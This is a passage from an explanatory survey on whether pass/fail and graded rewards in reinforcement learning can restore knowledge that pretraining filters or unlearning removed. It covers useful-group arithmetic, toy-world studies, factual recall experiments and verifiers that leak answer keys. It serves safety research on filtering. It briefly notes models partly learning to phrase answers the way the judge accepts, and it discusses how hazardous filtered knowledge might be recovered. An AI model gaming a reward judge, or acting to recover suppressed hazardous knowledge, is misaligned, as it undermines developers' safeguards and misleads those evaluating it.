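The researchers then replaced the pass/fail reward with one based on edit distance, the number of small changes needed to turn the model's text into the quotation. This raised Qwen3-1.7B to nearly 50%. Another model initially solved a competition mathematics problem 3.9% of the time. Pass/fail rewards raised that rate to 10.2%, while partial credit for five intermediate steps raised it to 92.2%.

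These results show that training can raise a low probability, but not that it can teach a model something it had never seen. The quotation is famous, so the models had probably seen it in pretraining. When Clay and colleagues first trained the mathematics model against the answer until the model never gave it, partial credit did not restore the answer within the run, although the model recovered many of the intermediate steps.

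Partial credit can also steer a model toward answers that are close but wrong. In the memorization experiment, a reward for getting close to the value did far worse than pass/fail. The network took 7,004 episodes to find the correct option among 10, and hadn't found it among 100 after 10,000 episodes, because it settled on values near the correct one. Clay and colleagues saw a milder effect in models they had first trained on the quotation. These models produced exact copies less often with the edit-distance reward than with pass/fail, probably because near misses earned almost as much reward as exact ones.

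Above all, the partial credit has to come from a source that has access to the answer. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested several remedies on a graph-search task that the base model never solved. Two of them gave credit for intermediate steps, estimating each step's value by letting the model continue from it and counting successes. The model never succeeded, so every estimate was zero. Training with these two methods for about five times longer made no difference. All the methods worked on an easier version of the task that the model solved 20% of the time before training.

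When a subject has been filtered out of the training data, a pass/fail reward on a long procedure may teach the model almost nothing about it, but a verifier that marks each step could be dangerous. The verifier can only mark each step if someone has built the missing knowledge into it or if it measures real-world results.

### Groups in which every attempt fails

As with the eight wrong guesses about Pellmere, a group in which every attempt fails produces no update, and neither does one in which every attempt passes. With n independent attempts and a pass rate of p, the chance that all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ and the chance that all pass is pⁿ. The chance of a useful group is therefore

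1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − pⁿ

The last two columns of the table give the average number of attempts the model makes for each useful group.

| Pass rate | Useful, groups of 8 | Useful, groups of 64 | Attempts per useful group of 8 | Attempts per useful group of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.2% | 100% | 8 | 64 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 99.9% | 14 | 64 |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 47% | 104 | 135 |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 6.2% | 1,004 | 1,032 |
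| 0.000001 | 0.0008% | 0.0064% | 1 million | 1 million |

Moderately hard problems usually produce useful groups. *DRIFT* (2026), which proposes a training method that sorts problems by difficulty, gives 83.2% as the minimum share of useful groups for pass rates between 0.2 and 0.8, with eight attempts per group. At very low pass rates, larger groups are more likely to include a success but need proportionally more attempts. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) proves that when success is the rarer outcome, getting a useful group takes at least 1/p attempts on average, where p is the pass rate, whatever the group size. Blind guessing also takes 1/p attempts on average to succeed.

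The paper's formulas also show that an average pass rate can hide the problem. A filtered model that scores 50% on a set of questions can learn from nearly every group if it passes each question half the time, but it learns nothing if it always passes half of the questions and never passes the others. A filter that removed some facts completely and missed others would produce the second pattern.

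Some training methods discard useless groups and draw new ones. In a simulation with 6,000 problems of realistic difficulty, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) found that replacing these groups gave the fastest learning but required 3.5 times as many samples. That increase is tolerable for ordinary mathematics problems, most of which are neither trivial nor hopeless. For a fact that the model guesses correctly once in a million tries, the method would have to discard about 125,000 groups of eight for each one it kept.

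Developers usually raise very low pass rates before reward training starts, so that the model succeeds often enough to learn. According to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post, this is a main purpose of "mid-training", a stage of further training on text close to the later tasks. For a filtered subject, the right text is what the filter removed.

### Thirty-five successful groups

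A single success rarely teaches a large model much, because each update is small. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) measured how many successes a run needs, using a puzzle world that allowed control over everything the models had seen.

In each puzzle, one to three obstacles block the exit of a room, and two tools lie beside each obstacle. A locked chest, for example, might come with a key and a hammer. In the normal world, the key works 80% of the time and the hammer does nothing. In a changed world, the key never works and the hammer does. A failed key produces the same message in both worlds, so the player can't tell bad luck from a changed lock. For a lock that changes in 5% of games, one failure raises the probability of a change to 21%, and a second raises it to 57%. The hammer is the better choice once that probability exceeds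 about 44%, so the best player tries the key twice and then switches.

The team wrote the whole pretraining corpus of 9 million games and trained small models on it from scratch, most with 10.7 million parameters. They varied how often the corpus showed a switch after two failures, from one decision in 23 down to one in 23,000, by changing how the scripted player behaved. They then trained the models using GRPO, with a reward of 1 for leaving the room in time. A standard run had 102,400 attempts.

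The model learned the switch in nine of ten runs with small groups when the corpus showed it in one decision out of 23, but in none of 90 runs when the corpus showed it in at most one out of 232. Those 90 runs lowered the small probability that the model gave to the hammer by a quarter to a half. The key still worked in most games, so training kept rewarding it.

Each of the nine rules tested paired an obstacle with its usual tool. The model learned to switch for none of the rules in 138 of 210 runs, for all nine in 53, and for only some in just 19. Two runs with the same settings could end with the model switching for every rule in one and for none in the other.

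Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could predict the chance that a model would learn the switch before training started. For each problem, they computed q, the chance that one attempt by the base model would switch at the right moment and win. The chance that a group of n attempts contains at least one such win is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, which is the useful-group formula without its last term. Adding this up over all the groups in a run gives the expected number of successful groups. Across 400 runs, the model had about a 10% chance of learning the switch with about 10 expected successful groups, 50% with about 35, and 90% with about 80.

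The number of successful groups predicted a run's outcome better than the number of successful attempts did. With the same 102,400 attempts, nine of ten runs succeeded with groups of 4 or 16, but only one of ten with groups of 256. A second successful attempt in the same group adds little because the group already favours the hammer. Showing the model a problem again does help, because it creates a new group. When the team showed the same 400 problems eight times instead of once, the number of successful runs rose from one to all ten.

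The count also explained the failures in runs with the switch at one decision in 232, where too few successful groups were likely within the budget. When the team gave 20 such runs four or eight times the budget, 15 learned the switch, close to the 15.1 the count had predicted. For a switch ten times rarer, the count implies that a 50% chance of learning it would take about 40 times the original budget. One long run succeeded for nine of ten models, but when the team split the same budget into eight restarts from the base model, only three of ten succeeded even once.

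The researchers then made twelve changes to the training recipe, including changes to the learning rate, the optimizer and the model size, which ranged from 1.3 million to 85 million parameters. Some changes raised the number of successful groups needed by up to threefold, but counting groups remained the best predictor throughout. They say the threshold of 35 is specific to their world and recipe, and their fitted curve failed to predict the results for some settings outside the range they tested.

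A failed experiment on a filtered model is therefore weak evidence that rewards can't teach the missing material. The run may have been too short, and a run with eight times the compute might succeed. To interpret a failure, researchers need to estimate the model's initial pass rate, which may take millions of samples if the rate is very low.

Experiments with ordinary language models fit this account loosely. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) applies reward training to a one-billion-parameter model at various points in its pretraining. After only 4 billion tokens, the model solved about 2% of grade-school mathematics problems, and reward training raised this to about 18% with the best of four random seeds. With other seeds the model didn't improve at all, but this instability disappeared after about 10 billion tokens of pretraining. The paper also compares groups of 5 attempts with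 groups of 64. Both reached similar peaks, but the small groups used less computation early on, especially for hard problems.

### A general skill spreads to cases never tried

In one of the puzzle runs, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the nine rules during reward training, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues attribute this to a general habit of trying the other tool after the default fails, which training reinforced with each win on any rule. They haven't looked inside the models to confirm this, but it would also account for the all-or-nothing pattern.

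Even if rewards can only strengthen what a model already does, the model has to succeed with a skill on some problems, not on every problem where it will later apply it. A filtered model could learn to plan experiments or check its calculations on harmless tasks, then apply these habits to a hazardous task it never practised.

Isolated facts don't spread in this way, so each one needs its own successful groups. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training run had 332,800 groups of 16 attempts, or about 333 groups per fact if divided equally among 1,000 facts. If the model has narrowed each fact to 64 equally likely candidates, about 74 groups per fact would succeed on average. With a million equally likely candidates per fact, only about five groups would succeed across all 1,000 facts.

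Nobody has measured how many successful groups it takes to teach a model a single fact. The number could be lower than 35, since learning one answer to one question is a smaller change than learning a habit. It could be higher, because nothing else in training reinforces that answer.

A correct guess may not be enough for a model to learn a missing fact. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) studied mathematics problems that models solved less than 10% of the time before reward training. Of those that the models solved at least once during training, about half never improved much. Ensuring that every group of eight attempts contained exactly one correct attempt did not help, and neither did relaxing the limits on how far the model could change. The updates from these problems pointed in different directions from the updates for the rest of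 the training set, so progress elsewhere didn't carry over to them. An isolated fact would similarly get little help from progress on other problems.

The comparison has a weakness. On many of the stubborn problems, the models had reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, which doesn't help on the next attempt. A bare fact involves no reasoning, so rewarding the right number should make that number more likely. Chen, He and Zhao also mention that with longer training, accuracy suddenly rose on some of the stubborn problems while it fell on new ones. That looks like memorization of individual answers, which is what relearning a list of facts would require.

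### How much pretraining exposure is enough

Filters miss some documents, so in practice a filtered model has usually seen a little of the subject being filtered out. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested how little prior exposure is enough for rewards to build on.

They trained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of computer-generated arithmetic problems. Most of the problems were about animals in zoos and took 2 to 20 operations to solve. The rest were about teachers and schools and took only two operations. The school problems made up 0%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the pretraining data. All the models then received the same reward training on about 200,000 problems, half about zoos and half about schools, with up to 20 operations.

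The researchers scored the models by whether at least one of 128 attempts was fully correct, including every intermediate step. With 0% or 0.1% exposure, reward training failed to produce the skill on school problems. With 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations, ten times as many as any school problem in pretraining had required. It raised the score by up to 60 percentage points.

The threshold is therefore between 0.1% and 1%, but the type of exposure matters as much as the amount. In another experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 0.1% was enough when the school problems in pretraining covered the full range of difficulty. Those models improved on school problems even when the reward training contained only other problems. In both experiments, 0.1% of the corpus is about 10 million tokens. A filter that leaves in a few thorough documents could be less effective than one that leaves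 in many brief mentions.

Reward training could also extend a skill in small steps. Models that had seen problems with at most 10 operations almost never solved ones with 15 to 20. Training them by reward on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which they sometimes solved, improved their performance on the harder range too. Training directly on problems with 17 to 20 operations did not help. Adding easier examples also worked on the graph-search task, after other attempts had failed. A developer can teach a skill in steps like these because learning each level makes success at the next more likely, but Pellmere's step count has no easier version that would make the model more likely to guess 212.

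### From toy worlds to facts

Unlike tests on commercial models, whose exact training data nobody knows, these experiments can show cause and effect because the researchers wrote every training document. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could also measure probabilities as low as one in 100,000 directly rather than by sampling. The finding that success depends on the initial pass rate and the budget is therefore well supported, at least for small models and GRPO.

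The numerical thresholds transfer much less well. A developer could not treat either 35 successful groups or 1% exposure as a safe limit for a large model. The puzzle team tried to extend the work to OLMo-3-7B, an open model with ordinary pretraining. It won only 60% of even the normal games, mostly because it replied with invalid actions, and the team could not run reward training on it.

More fundamentally, neither toy experiment removed a piece of information that the model then had to produce from nothing. The game lists the valid actions at every step, including the hammer, so the model only had to choose it more often. In the arithmetic experiment, each problem stated all the numbers needed to solve it, and the models needed more practice with the setting. A filtered model asked about Pellmere has to produce 212 without seeing it in a list of options.

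## Facts a model half knows and facts it never saw

A model can fail the Pellmere question for different reasons, and a pass/fail reward has a different effect in each case.

The fact may be latent in the model. Suppose the filter missed an old visitors' guide that mentions the 212 steps, and the model gives that number in one attempt out of 500. Rewards can reinforce those rare correct answers.

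The model may be able to derive a fact it never saw. Perhaps it never read that the tower has 212 steps, but did read that the tower has four flights of 53 steps each. It fails because it answers immediately instead of multiplying. Rewards can teach it to work out the answer first, and rewards for questions about other buildings also help because they teach the same habit.

If the fact is absent, the model can only guess, and with 200 equally likely step counts it is right once in 200 attempts.

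In this example the absent fact has a higher pass rate than the latent one, so you can't tell from the pass rate alone which kind of fact a model is missing. A policy gradient also reinforces a lucky guess in the same way as a real memory. Practice at recalling facts may help a model recall other latent facts, and practice at calculating helps it derive others, but learning the Pellmere answer from a lucky guess doesn't help with the next lighthouse. Testing a model on questions outside the training set can therefore reveal latent and derivable knowledge, but not facts the model learned by guessing.

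### Rewards for recalling facts

*Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind on unfiltered models. The team told the models to answer short factual questions immediately, without reasoning or access to documents. A larger language model compared each answer with an answer key and gave a reward of 1 or 0. The team used GRPO with five answers per group and went through the training questions eight times, so each model made 40 attempts at each question.

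They took three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each from a different family, and trained each one separately on four public sets of questions. Natural Questions comes from real web searches and TriviaQA from quizzes. PopQA includes many obscure people and works, and SimpleQA is especially hard for language models.

To keep trained facts out of the tests, the researchers searched for training questions worded like each test question. They then used a language model to check whether each pair asked for the same fact, and dropped the test question if it did. This removed 310 of the 3,610 test questions in Natural Questions.

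| Accuracy before → after | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 30.2% → 46.4% | 22.8% → 36.9% | 21.4% → 34.1% |
| TriviaQA | 63.5% → 69.9% | 54.9% → 65.9% | 49.4% → 59.9% |
| PopQA | 23.5% → 31.4% | 21.1% → 27.5% | 17.0% → 22.3% |
| SimpleQA | 5.4% → 4.7% | 3.6% → 4.3% | 4.2% → 3.9% |

Accuracy on Natural Questions rose by more than half for all three models, but accuracy on SimpleQA did not improve consistently. A Qwen model with 72 billion parameters also improved on Natural Questions, from 34.6% to 49.6%. Taking the most common of 32 answers from the original model helped very little.

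Supervised fine-tuning on the same questions and answers changed accuracy on Natural Questions by less than three points. The models learned the training answers without getting better at other questions. But on PopQA, supervised fine-tuning improved accuracy at least about three-quarters as much as rewards did, so how much better rewards work depends on the questions.

Some of the measured gain may come from the judge's errors. Yang and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of human annotators on 100 answers from before training and 100 from after. The judge never accepted an answer that the humans rejected, which is good evidence that the models hadn't learned to get wrong answers past it. But it rejected 11 of the 56 correct answers from before training and only 5 of the 64 from after. Accuracy in this sample therefore rose 14 points by the judge's count, from 45% to 59%, but only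 8 points by the humans' count, from 56% to 64%. The sample is too small to measure the effect precisely, but the models probably learned both to recall more and to phrase answers in ways the judge recognized.

When Yang and colleagues rewarded only exact matches with the answer key, the gains on Natural Questions shrank to between one and four points. They explain that correct answers worded differently then earned nothing, which made rewards much rarer.

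### Which answers the training corrected

The researchers next looked at test questions that each original model had answered wrongly under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. They sampled 128 answers to each question from the original model and counted how many were right. They also checked whether the trained model answered the question correctly. The table gives approximate results for Natural Questions.

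| Right answers in 128 samples before training | Questions corrected by training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6–13% |
| 9–16 | 52% |
| 65 or more | 84% |

No reward had depended on these answers, so training could not have supplied them. The models most likely already stored many of the facts and became better at producing them. Some corrections in the top row may instead be better guesses, since training could also teach a model to name a plausible person or place more often.

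Sampling more answers supports the same explanation. One or two answers from a trained model were as likely to include the right one as 16 or 32 answers from the original model. When each model gave 256 answers, the gap narrowed substantially. The original models could therefore already produce most of these answers, but rarely did.

The team also tested which training questions helped most. They sorted the questions in TriviaQA and Natural Questions by how many of 128 sampled answers were right, then trained models on equal-sized subsets. The hardest questions, with no right answers, made up about 18% of the training data. Training on them alone produced 83% of the gain from the full training set. Questions with 3 to 64 right answers produced 70%, and those with 65 or more produced 31%.

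These percentages come from separate runs, so they don't add up to 100%. The other questions contributed more than the 17% one might infer from the first figure. A mixture of the hardest questions and those with 3 to 64 right answers matched the full gain.

Questions the model had never answered correctly were the most useful. The average reward on them started close to zero and rose steadily, so the model did produce some right answers during training. Easy questions often produce groups in which every attempt succeeds, and such groups provide no update.

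### What 128 failures can and cannot show

A model may know a fact and still not produce it in 128 attempts. If its pass rate is one in 500, all 128 attempts will be wrong 77% of the time. Even at a pass rate of 2.3%, this happens about 5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore treat their count as a measure of how easily a model produces a fact, not as proof of whether the model stored it.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because a right answer during training may be a guess. If the model never learned a fact and considers 200 answers equally likely, it has an 18% chance of guessing correctly at least once in 40 attempts. The rising rewards on the hardest training questions could therefore reflect both recovered knowledge and reinforced guesses.

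The main results can't separate the two, because the team tested the models on facts they had not trained on. This was the right way to test whether recall improved in general, but the rewards carried no information about the test answers, so the experiment could hardly have shown models learning new facts. The conclusion that rewards mostly redistribute existing knowledge is well supported for recall on new questions. It remains unknown how many of the trained facts the models lacked at first, and how many of those they learned.

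The SimpleQA result is the most relevant to filtering. The models began with an accuracy of 4–5%, so they rarely earned a reward, and this set had only 2,000 training questions. But rare rewards can't be the whole explanation, because models that had trained successfully on the other sets did not reliably improve on SimpleQA either. Most likely, they had never stored most of these facts, or had stored them too weakly for better recall to help. A thoroughly filtered subject should resemble SimpleQA more than Natural Questions.

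### Searching through stored knowledge

Models that reason before answering can also recall facts in stages. In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) studied questions about classification systems, such as the numerical codes hospitals use for procedures. A standard chat model tends to guess a code's meaning directly, while a reasoning model is more likely to recall the chapter first, then the range of codes, then the individual procedure.

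The researchers told the standard models to go through these levels before answering. On medical codes, this raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 54% to 72% and shrank the gap between it and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, from 24 points to less than 8. Most of the gap therefore came from how V3 searched for the answers, not from missing knowledge. On questions about patent categories, V3 recalled short paths through the classification better than R1 but longer ones worse. That comparison used only 20 questions per path length.

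Published models differ in more than their use of rewards, so the team also ran a controlled experiment with PopQA. They searched large text collections to see how often each fact's subject and answer appeared together. They trained the model on facts whose subject and answer never did, and tested it on facts whose subject and answer often did. Both sets included only facts that the model had failed to answer in three tries. The sets also covered different kinds of relation, so if training asked for birthplaces, the test did not.

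Reward training raised accuracy on the test facts from 0% to 10.1% for a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters and to 7.05% for one with 30 billion. Supervised training on the same data reached less than 1% for both models, so the gain is unlikely to have come merely from asking difficult questions again. Qwen's training data is not public, so the text search is only a proxy for what it contained.

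The researchers found that sampling new answers during training mattered most. Accuracy reached 2.4% when they fine-tuned the original model on correct answers sampled from it once, and 9.6% when they drew new answers from the updated model for every batch. The second result was statistically indistinguishable from GRPO's. Yang and colleagues, however, found that GRPO clearly beat a similar method on Natural Questions, which they attributed partly to GRPO's penalties for wrong answers.

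These results matter when a filter misses some documents. Training a model on harmless trivia could also make it better at recalling hazardous facts from those documents, even if the answer key contained no hazardous information. However, the effect in the controlled experiment was modest, and better recall does not help a model produce facts it never stored.

### Facts that a model can work out

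Researchers disagree about whether outcome rewards can give a model abilities that it lacked. Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that reward training makes a model succeed in fewer attempts, but doesn't widen the range of problems it can solve given many attempts. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, found evidence for both sides in chess models trained from scratch. For the larger models, rewards improved success on the first attempt but left success within 16 attempts almost unchanged. On hard puzzles, training sometimes lifted correct moves from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also reinforced wrong moves. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, make a stronger case for new abilities. They taught a model the individual steps of an invented symbol-rewriting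 game, then rewarded only correct final answers. In 1,024 attempts per problem, the original model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels. The trained model could reliably solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts, because it had learned to combine several steps into one valid move. This shows that rewards can build new procedures from rules a model already knows. It doesn't show that rewards can supply a missing rule, because pretraining had already taught the model all the basic ones.

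Whether a fact is derivable also depends on the model. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) used unlearning to suppress 20 well-known algorithms, one at a time, in models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They then gave the models programming tasks that required the suppressed algorithm. The models could run code, and tests determined whether each solution passed. After a failure, a second copy of the model diagnosed the problem to guide the next try.

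Each of the three models had 128 trials per algorithm. Without hints, the models recovered 11 of the 20 algorithms between them. Difficulty ratings from a programming website predicted the results well. The models recovered 11 of the 12 algorithms in the easier group and none of the six in the harder one. The remaining two had no rating in either group. With step-by-step hints, both reasoning models recovered all 20 at least once, so they could write the programs once they had the idea. In tests on one model, the written diagnoses raised the share of successful trials from 20.5% to 30.1%, but the model recovered no new algorithms.

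The models may have derived fewer than eleven algorithms, because unlearning can leave traces of the original knowledge. In a simpler test, Zhao and colleagues left the weights unchanged but prevented models from writing an algorithm's name. This lowered the average success rate by 23 percentage points, which suggests that the models often relied on the name to recall the method.

If a model never finds an algorithm that follows from known mathematics, the result for a developer is much the same as if the algorithm were a fact missing from the training data. But a more capable model might find it, so a filter that works well for a small model could be less effective for a larger one, even if both learn from the same text.

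### Suppressed knowledge and filtered knowledge

Refusal training leaves hazardous knowledge in the weights, and unlearning often leaves part of it there. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning methods, describes earlier research that recovered some supposedly erased knowledge by fine-tuning models on loosely related text. The benchmark tests for such recovery with text that doesn't contain the answers, so any answer a model recovers must have survived in its weights or been derivable from what remained.

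Sampling may not detect this surviving knowledge. In one experiment in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), unlearning reduced a model's accuracy on the erased material from 78.9% to zero. Methods that changed the weights slightly or not at all did not restore the knowledge, but further training did.

*Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby et al., 2026) found a similar gap using invented facts, such as a metal that melts when it gets cold. A small Qwen model was taught 20 facts in sequence, and learning later facts often made it fail on earlier ones. In 54 cases where training had simply repeated each fact, the model failed every question about an earlier fact, yet the sentence stating that fact kept a median of 69% of the increase in log-probability it had gained from training. This shows that a model can keep a measurable trace of a fact it can't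 give as an answer, though it doesn't prove that rewards could recover the fact. Developers checking a filter should therefore measure the probabilities of correct statements as well as count right answers.

At first, a pass/fail reward can't reinforce such a deeply suppressed fact any more than it can an absent one, because the model never produces either. But rewards for other questions also change the weights, and those changes could make the suppressed fact easier to recall. This may have happened to some of the answers that Yang and colleagues never saw in 128 samples.

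What pass/fail rewards can teach depends heavily on what remains in the model. Suppose, for example, that a hazardous subject consists of 1,000 facts. A leaky filter leaves 100 of them latent, each with a pass rate of one in 100. The other 900 are absent, each with about a million equally likely answers. If a run the size of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's were divided equally among the facts, it would include about 49 successful groups for each latent fact but only about five for all 900 absent facts together.

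The model's score might then rise from almost nothing to 10%. Almost all of that gain would come from rewards amplifying what the filter missed, although it would look as if they had taught the model the filtered subject. If the developer had instead suppressed the subject after training and left all 1,000 facts with a pass rate of one in 100, each fact would produce about 49 successful groups, and the same rewards might restore most of the subject.

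A thorough filter leaves less knowledge for rewards to amplify. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best for precise knowledge that appears in a small share of documents, and less well for general behaviour such as toxicity. Rathi and Radford found that filtered models could still recognize text from the removed subject almost as well as unfiltered ones, and that the gap closed as models grew. Filtering individual tokens made it easier to train models to refuse questions about the subject, but filtering whole documents made it harder. Developers can therefore combine filtering with refusal training, though fine-tuning could still undo the refusals.

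Suppressing knowledge during pretraining may add further protection. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) pretrained models on filtered text and periodically adjusted the weights to make the models worse at predicting medical text. To predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model, a one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text as a model trained with filtering alone. This experiment measured resistance to learning from documents. The method might also make correct guesses rarer in reward training, but that would need a separate test.

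No published experiment appears to have tested the central question directly by taking a model pretrained on filtered data, training it with outcome rewards on the missing subject, and counting the facts it learned. The closest result comes from an earlier version of the paper by Zhao and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning on an unlearned model during the task itself. The model recovered Strassen's algorithm, a fast method for multiplying matrices, but it had a step-by-step hint that supplied much of the missing knowledge. Unlearning may also have left some of the algorithm in the weights.

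Invented facts would allow a cleaner test. Researchers could pretrain one model on text that includes the step counts of 1,000 imaginary lighthouses, and another on the same text without them. They could then suppress the step counts in the first model, train both models with pass/fail rewards on half of the lighthouses, and test them on all 1,000. If the first model improved on the half it hadn't trained on, the rewards would have helped it recall facts it had already learned. If the second improved on the half it trained on, it would have learned facts missing from its pretraining text by guessing, and the researchers could count how many attempts each fact took.

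## Rewards that pass on what the verifier knows

Finding an absent fact by guessing takes many attempts only when there are many possible answers. Suppose a model is asked whether the lighthouse at Pellmere has more than 200 steps. A model that knows nothing about the lighthouse will guess correctly half the time, and a single reward shows the correct answer whether the guess was right or wrong. If the model answers "no" and earns 0, the answer must be "yes".

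With each attempt, the model therefore gets information from the verifier through the reward. If the verifier contains facts about a subject, training can copy them into the model one reward at a time, even if a filter removed them from the pretraining text.

### Facts small enough for one reward

A pass/fail reward still gives at most one bit per episode, but learning a yes/no fact with equally likely answers takes only one bit. A four-option question takes two. A guesser that never repeats a wrong option finds the right one in at most four tries, and three failures are enough to identify it.

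A table recording whether people in each of 100 villages can see each of 1,000 lighthouse lamps has 100,000 yes/no entries. If half of them are "yes", pass/fail rewards can convey the whole table, or 12.5 kilobytes, in 100,000 episodes. A model needs about a million attempts to guess a single open-ended 20-bit fact correctly once, which is ten times as many episodes for one five-thousandth of the information.

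GRPO falls short of this ideal because it learns only from groups in which some answers pass and others fail. Such groups become rare if the model answers "no" almost every time, which training can teach it to do when most entries in the table are "no". A run the size of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's would still provide three groups for every entry, but that may be too few for the model to remember them all.

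The number of guesses a model needs to learn a fact also depends on how the question is written. If a model considers 200 step counts equally likely, the open question about Pellmere takes 200 guesses on average. A four-option version takes far fewer because the prompt narrows the 200 candidates to four. The prompt supplies 5.6 of the 7.6 bits needed to identify the answer, so the reward only needs to supply the other two. Anyone with the answer key could also split the fact into eight yes/no questions, such as whether the count exceeds 200 and whether it exceeds 210. The model would then have to combine eight separate answers to produce 212, which none of the rewards trained it to do.

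Large answer keys of this kind already exist. For *OwkinZero*, Bigaud, Cabeli and colleagues (2025) wrote more than 300,000 biology questions, mostly two-option or true/false, and used rewards to train models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on them. Most of the public models they tested beforehand did about as well as guessing on most of the question sets. The trained models beat larger commercial ones. The largest set has 127,069 true/false training statements about how genes behave in particular cancers, so its answer key holds at most 16 kilobytes. Those answers came from Owkin's own measurements, so they are unlikely to have been in the models' pretraining data.

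### Graded scores and wrong ones

A verifier that returns a score can give the model more than one bit of information per episode. A whole number from 0 to 100, for example, carries up to 6.7 bits. This is why two attempts were enough with the simulated climber at Pellmere.

Noise reduces the amount. If random errors follow a bell curve, a score carries at most

½ × log₂(1 + variance of the true scores / variance of the noise)

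bits. Suppose the true scores of different attempts have a standard deviation of 30 points. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10, the score carries at most 1.66 bits. If the noise is as large as the differences between attempts, the limit falls to half a bit, which is less than a reliable yes/no label carries.

A learned scorer, meaning a model trained to predict what an experiment would show, makes a different kind of error. It usually repeats the same wrong answer, so asking again doesn't help, and the model being trained learns the scorer's mistakes along with everything else. If the scorer gets one in ten yes/no entries wrong, each reward still carries a full bit about the scorer but only 0.53 bits about the lighthouses.

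GRPO also discards some of the information in a graded score. If a scorer is 90% confident in "yes", it might give "yes" a reward of 0.9 and "no" a reward of 0.1. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so the advantages are the same as for rewards of 1 and 0, or of 0.51 and 0.49. They don't reflect the scorer's confidence unless some other part of the reward varies within the group.

A reward also cannot pass on anything the verifier doesn't check. In one experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a language model had to convert a string of digits into twelve new digits, but the verifier checked only the last two. An answer with those two right and the other ten wrong received the same reward as a perfect one.

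### A biological model as the verifier

Istrate, Milletari and colleagues at the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (*rbio1*, 2025) trained a language model in biology using a learned scorer, which is a model fitted to past experiments. They wanted to find out whether its predictions could replace laboratory experiments, which are too slow and costly to check every attempt. The scorer can check as many attempts as training requires.

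Their questions came from PerturbQA, a public benchmark built on experiments with four human cell lines. Each question is whether reducing one gene's activity (a knockdown) would measurably change another gene's activity in a given cell line. The language model reasons and then answers yes or no.

The researchers compared several sources of reward. A hard reward was 1 if the answer matched the experimental result and 0 if it didn't. A soft reward was a probability from a tiny neural network, with two layers and 64 hidden units, that they had trained on experimental results. Another soft reward measured how well the model's text agreed with the Gene Ontology, a public database of what genes do. All versions also received smaller rewards for using the right format and mentioning the genes in the question.

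Training started from Qwen2.5-3B, a general model with 3 billion parameters, and used GRPO with four answers per question. With a single verifier, it took 100,000 steps, or about ten days on eight GPUs. The table shows results for all four cell lines together. F1 combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of real effects the model finds. Balanced accuracy averages the model's accuracy on questions whose correct answer is "yes" and its accuracy on those whose correct answer is "no", so guessing scores 0.5.

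| Model | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B before training | 0.231 | 0.522 |
| GEARS, a specialised prediction model | 0.296 | 0.588 |
| SUMMER, a language model prompted with retrieved evidence | 0.695 | 0.799 |
| rbio1 with the network's predictions as rewards | 0.669 | 0.855 |
| rbio1 with experimental results as rewards | 0.750 | 0.883 |

The untrained model did barely better than guessing. After training with rewards based only on the network's predictions, it did almost as well as after training with rewards based on experimental results. Prompting the model to evaluate each step raised the F1 scores further, to 0.714 with the network's rewards and 0.786 with the experimental ones.

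Combining rewards from different verifiers also worked better than using either alone. With a fifth of the training data, the network's rewards gave an F1 of 0.588 and experimental rewards gave 0.578, while a random mixture of the two gave 0.648. The two verifiers had scored different questions, so the mixture exposed the model to more biology.

The test questions cover knockdowns absent from the training questions. To test new cell lines as well, Istrate and colleagues fitted the network to three lines and used its predictions for the fourth as rewards. The resulting models did about as well as ones trained on experimental results, finding more of the real effects but also producing more false alarms. In a separate comparison that used only experimental rewards, leaving the tested cell line out of training lowered F1 by about five points and accuracy by two to four.

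These results show that information passed from measurements into a small network, and from there into a language model, through scores alone, but they don't identify what kind of information it was.

### How far a lookup table gets

Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Plausibility Is Not Prediction*, found that a simple lookup table does well on the same benchmark. The table ignores which gene the experiment knocked down. It records how often each measured gene responded in the training data and predicts that a gene which usually responded will respond again.

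This table reached an F1 of 0.734 and an accuracy of 93.5% on one of the four cell lines. The best rbio1 score without the extra prompt was 0.750 across all four lines. The two figures cover different sets of questions, and Yuan and colleagues did not test rbio1. Still, a model could apparently reach most of that score by learning one number per gene.

The same shortcut works for the lighthouses. A tall lighthouse on a headland is visible from nearly every village, so a model that learned which lighthouses are easy to see could answer most questions correctly without knowing where any village is.

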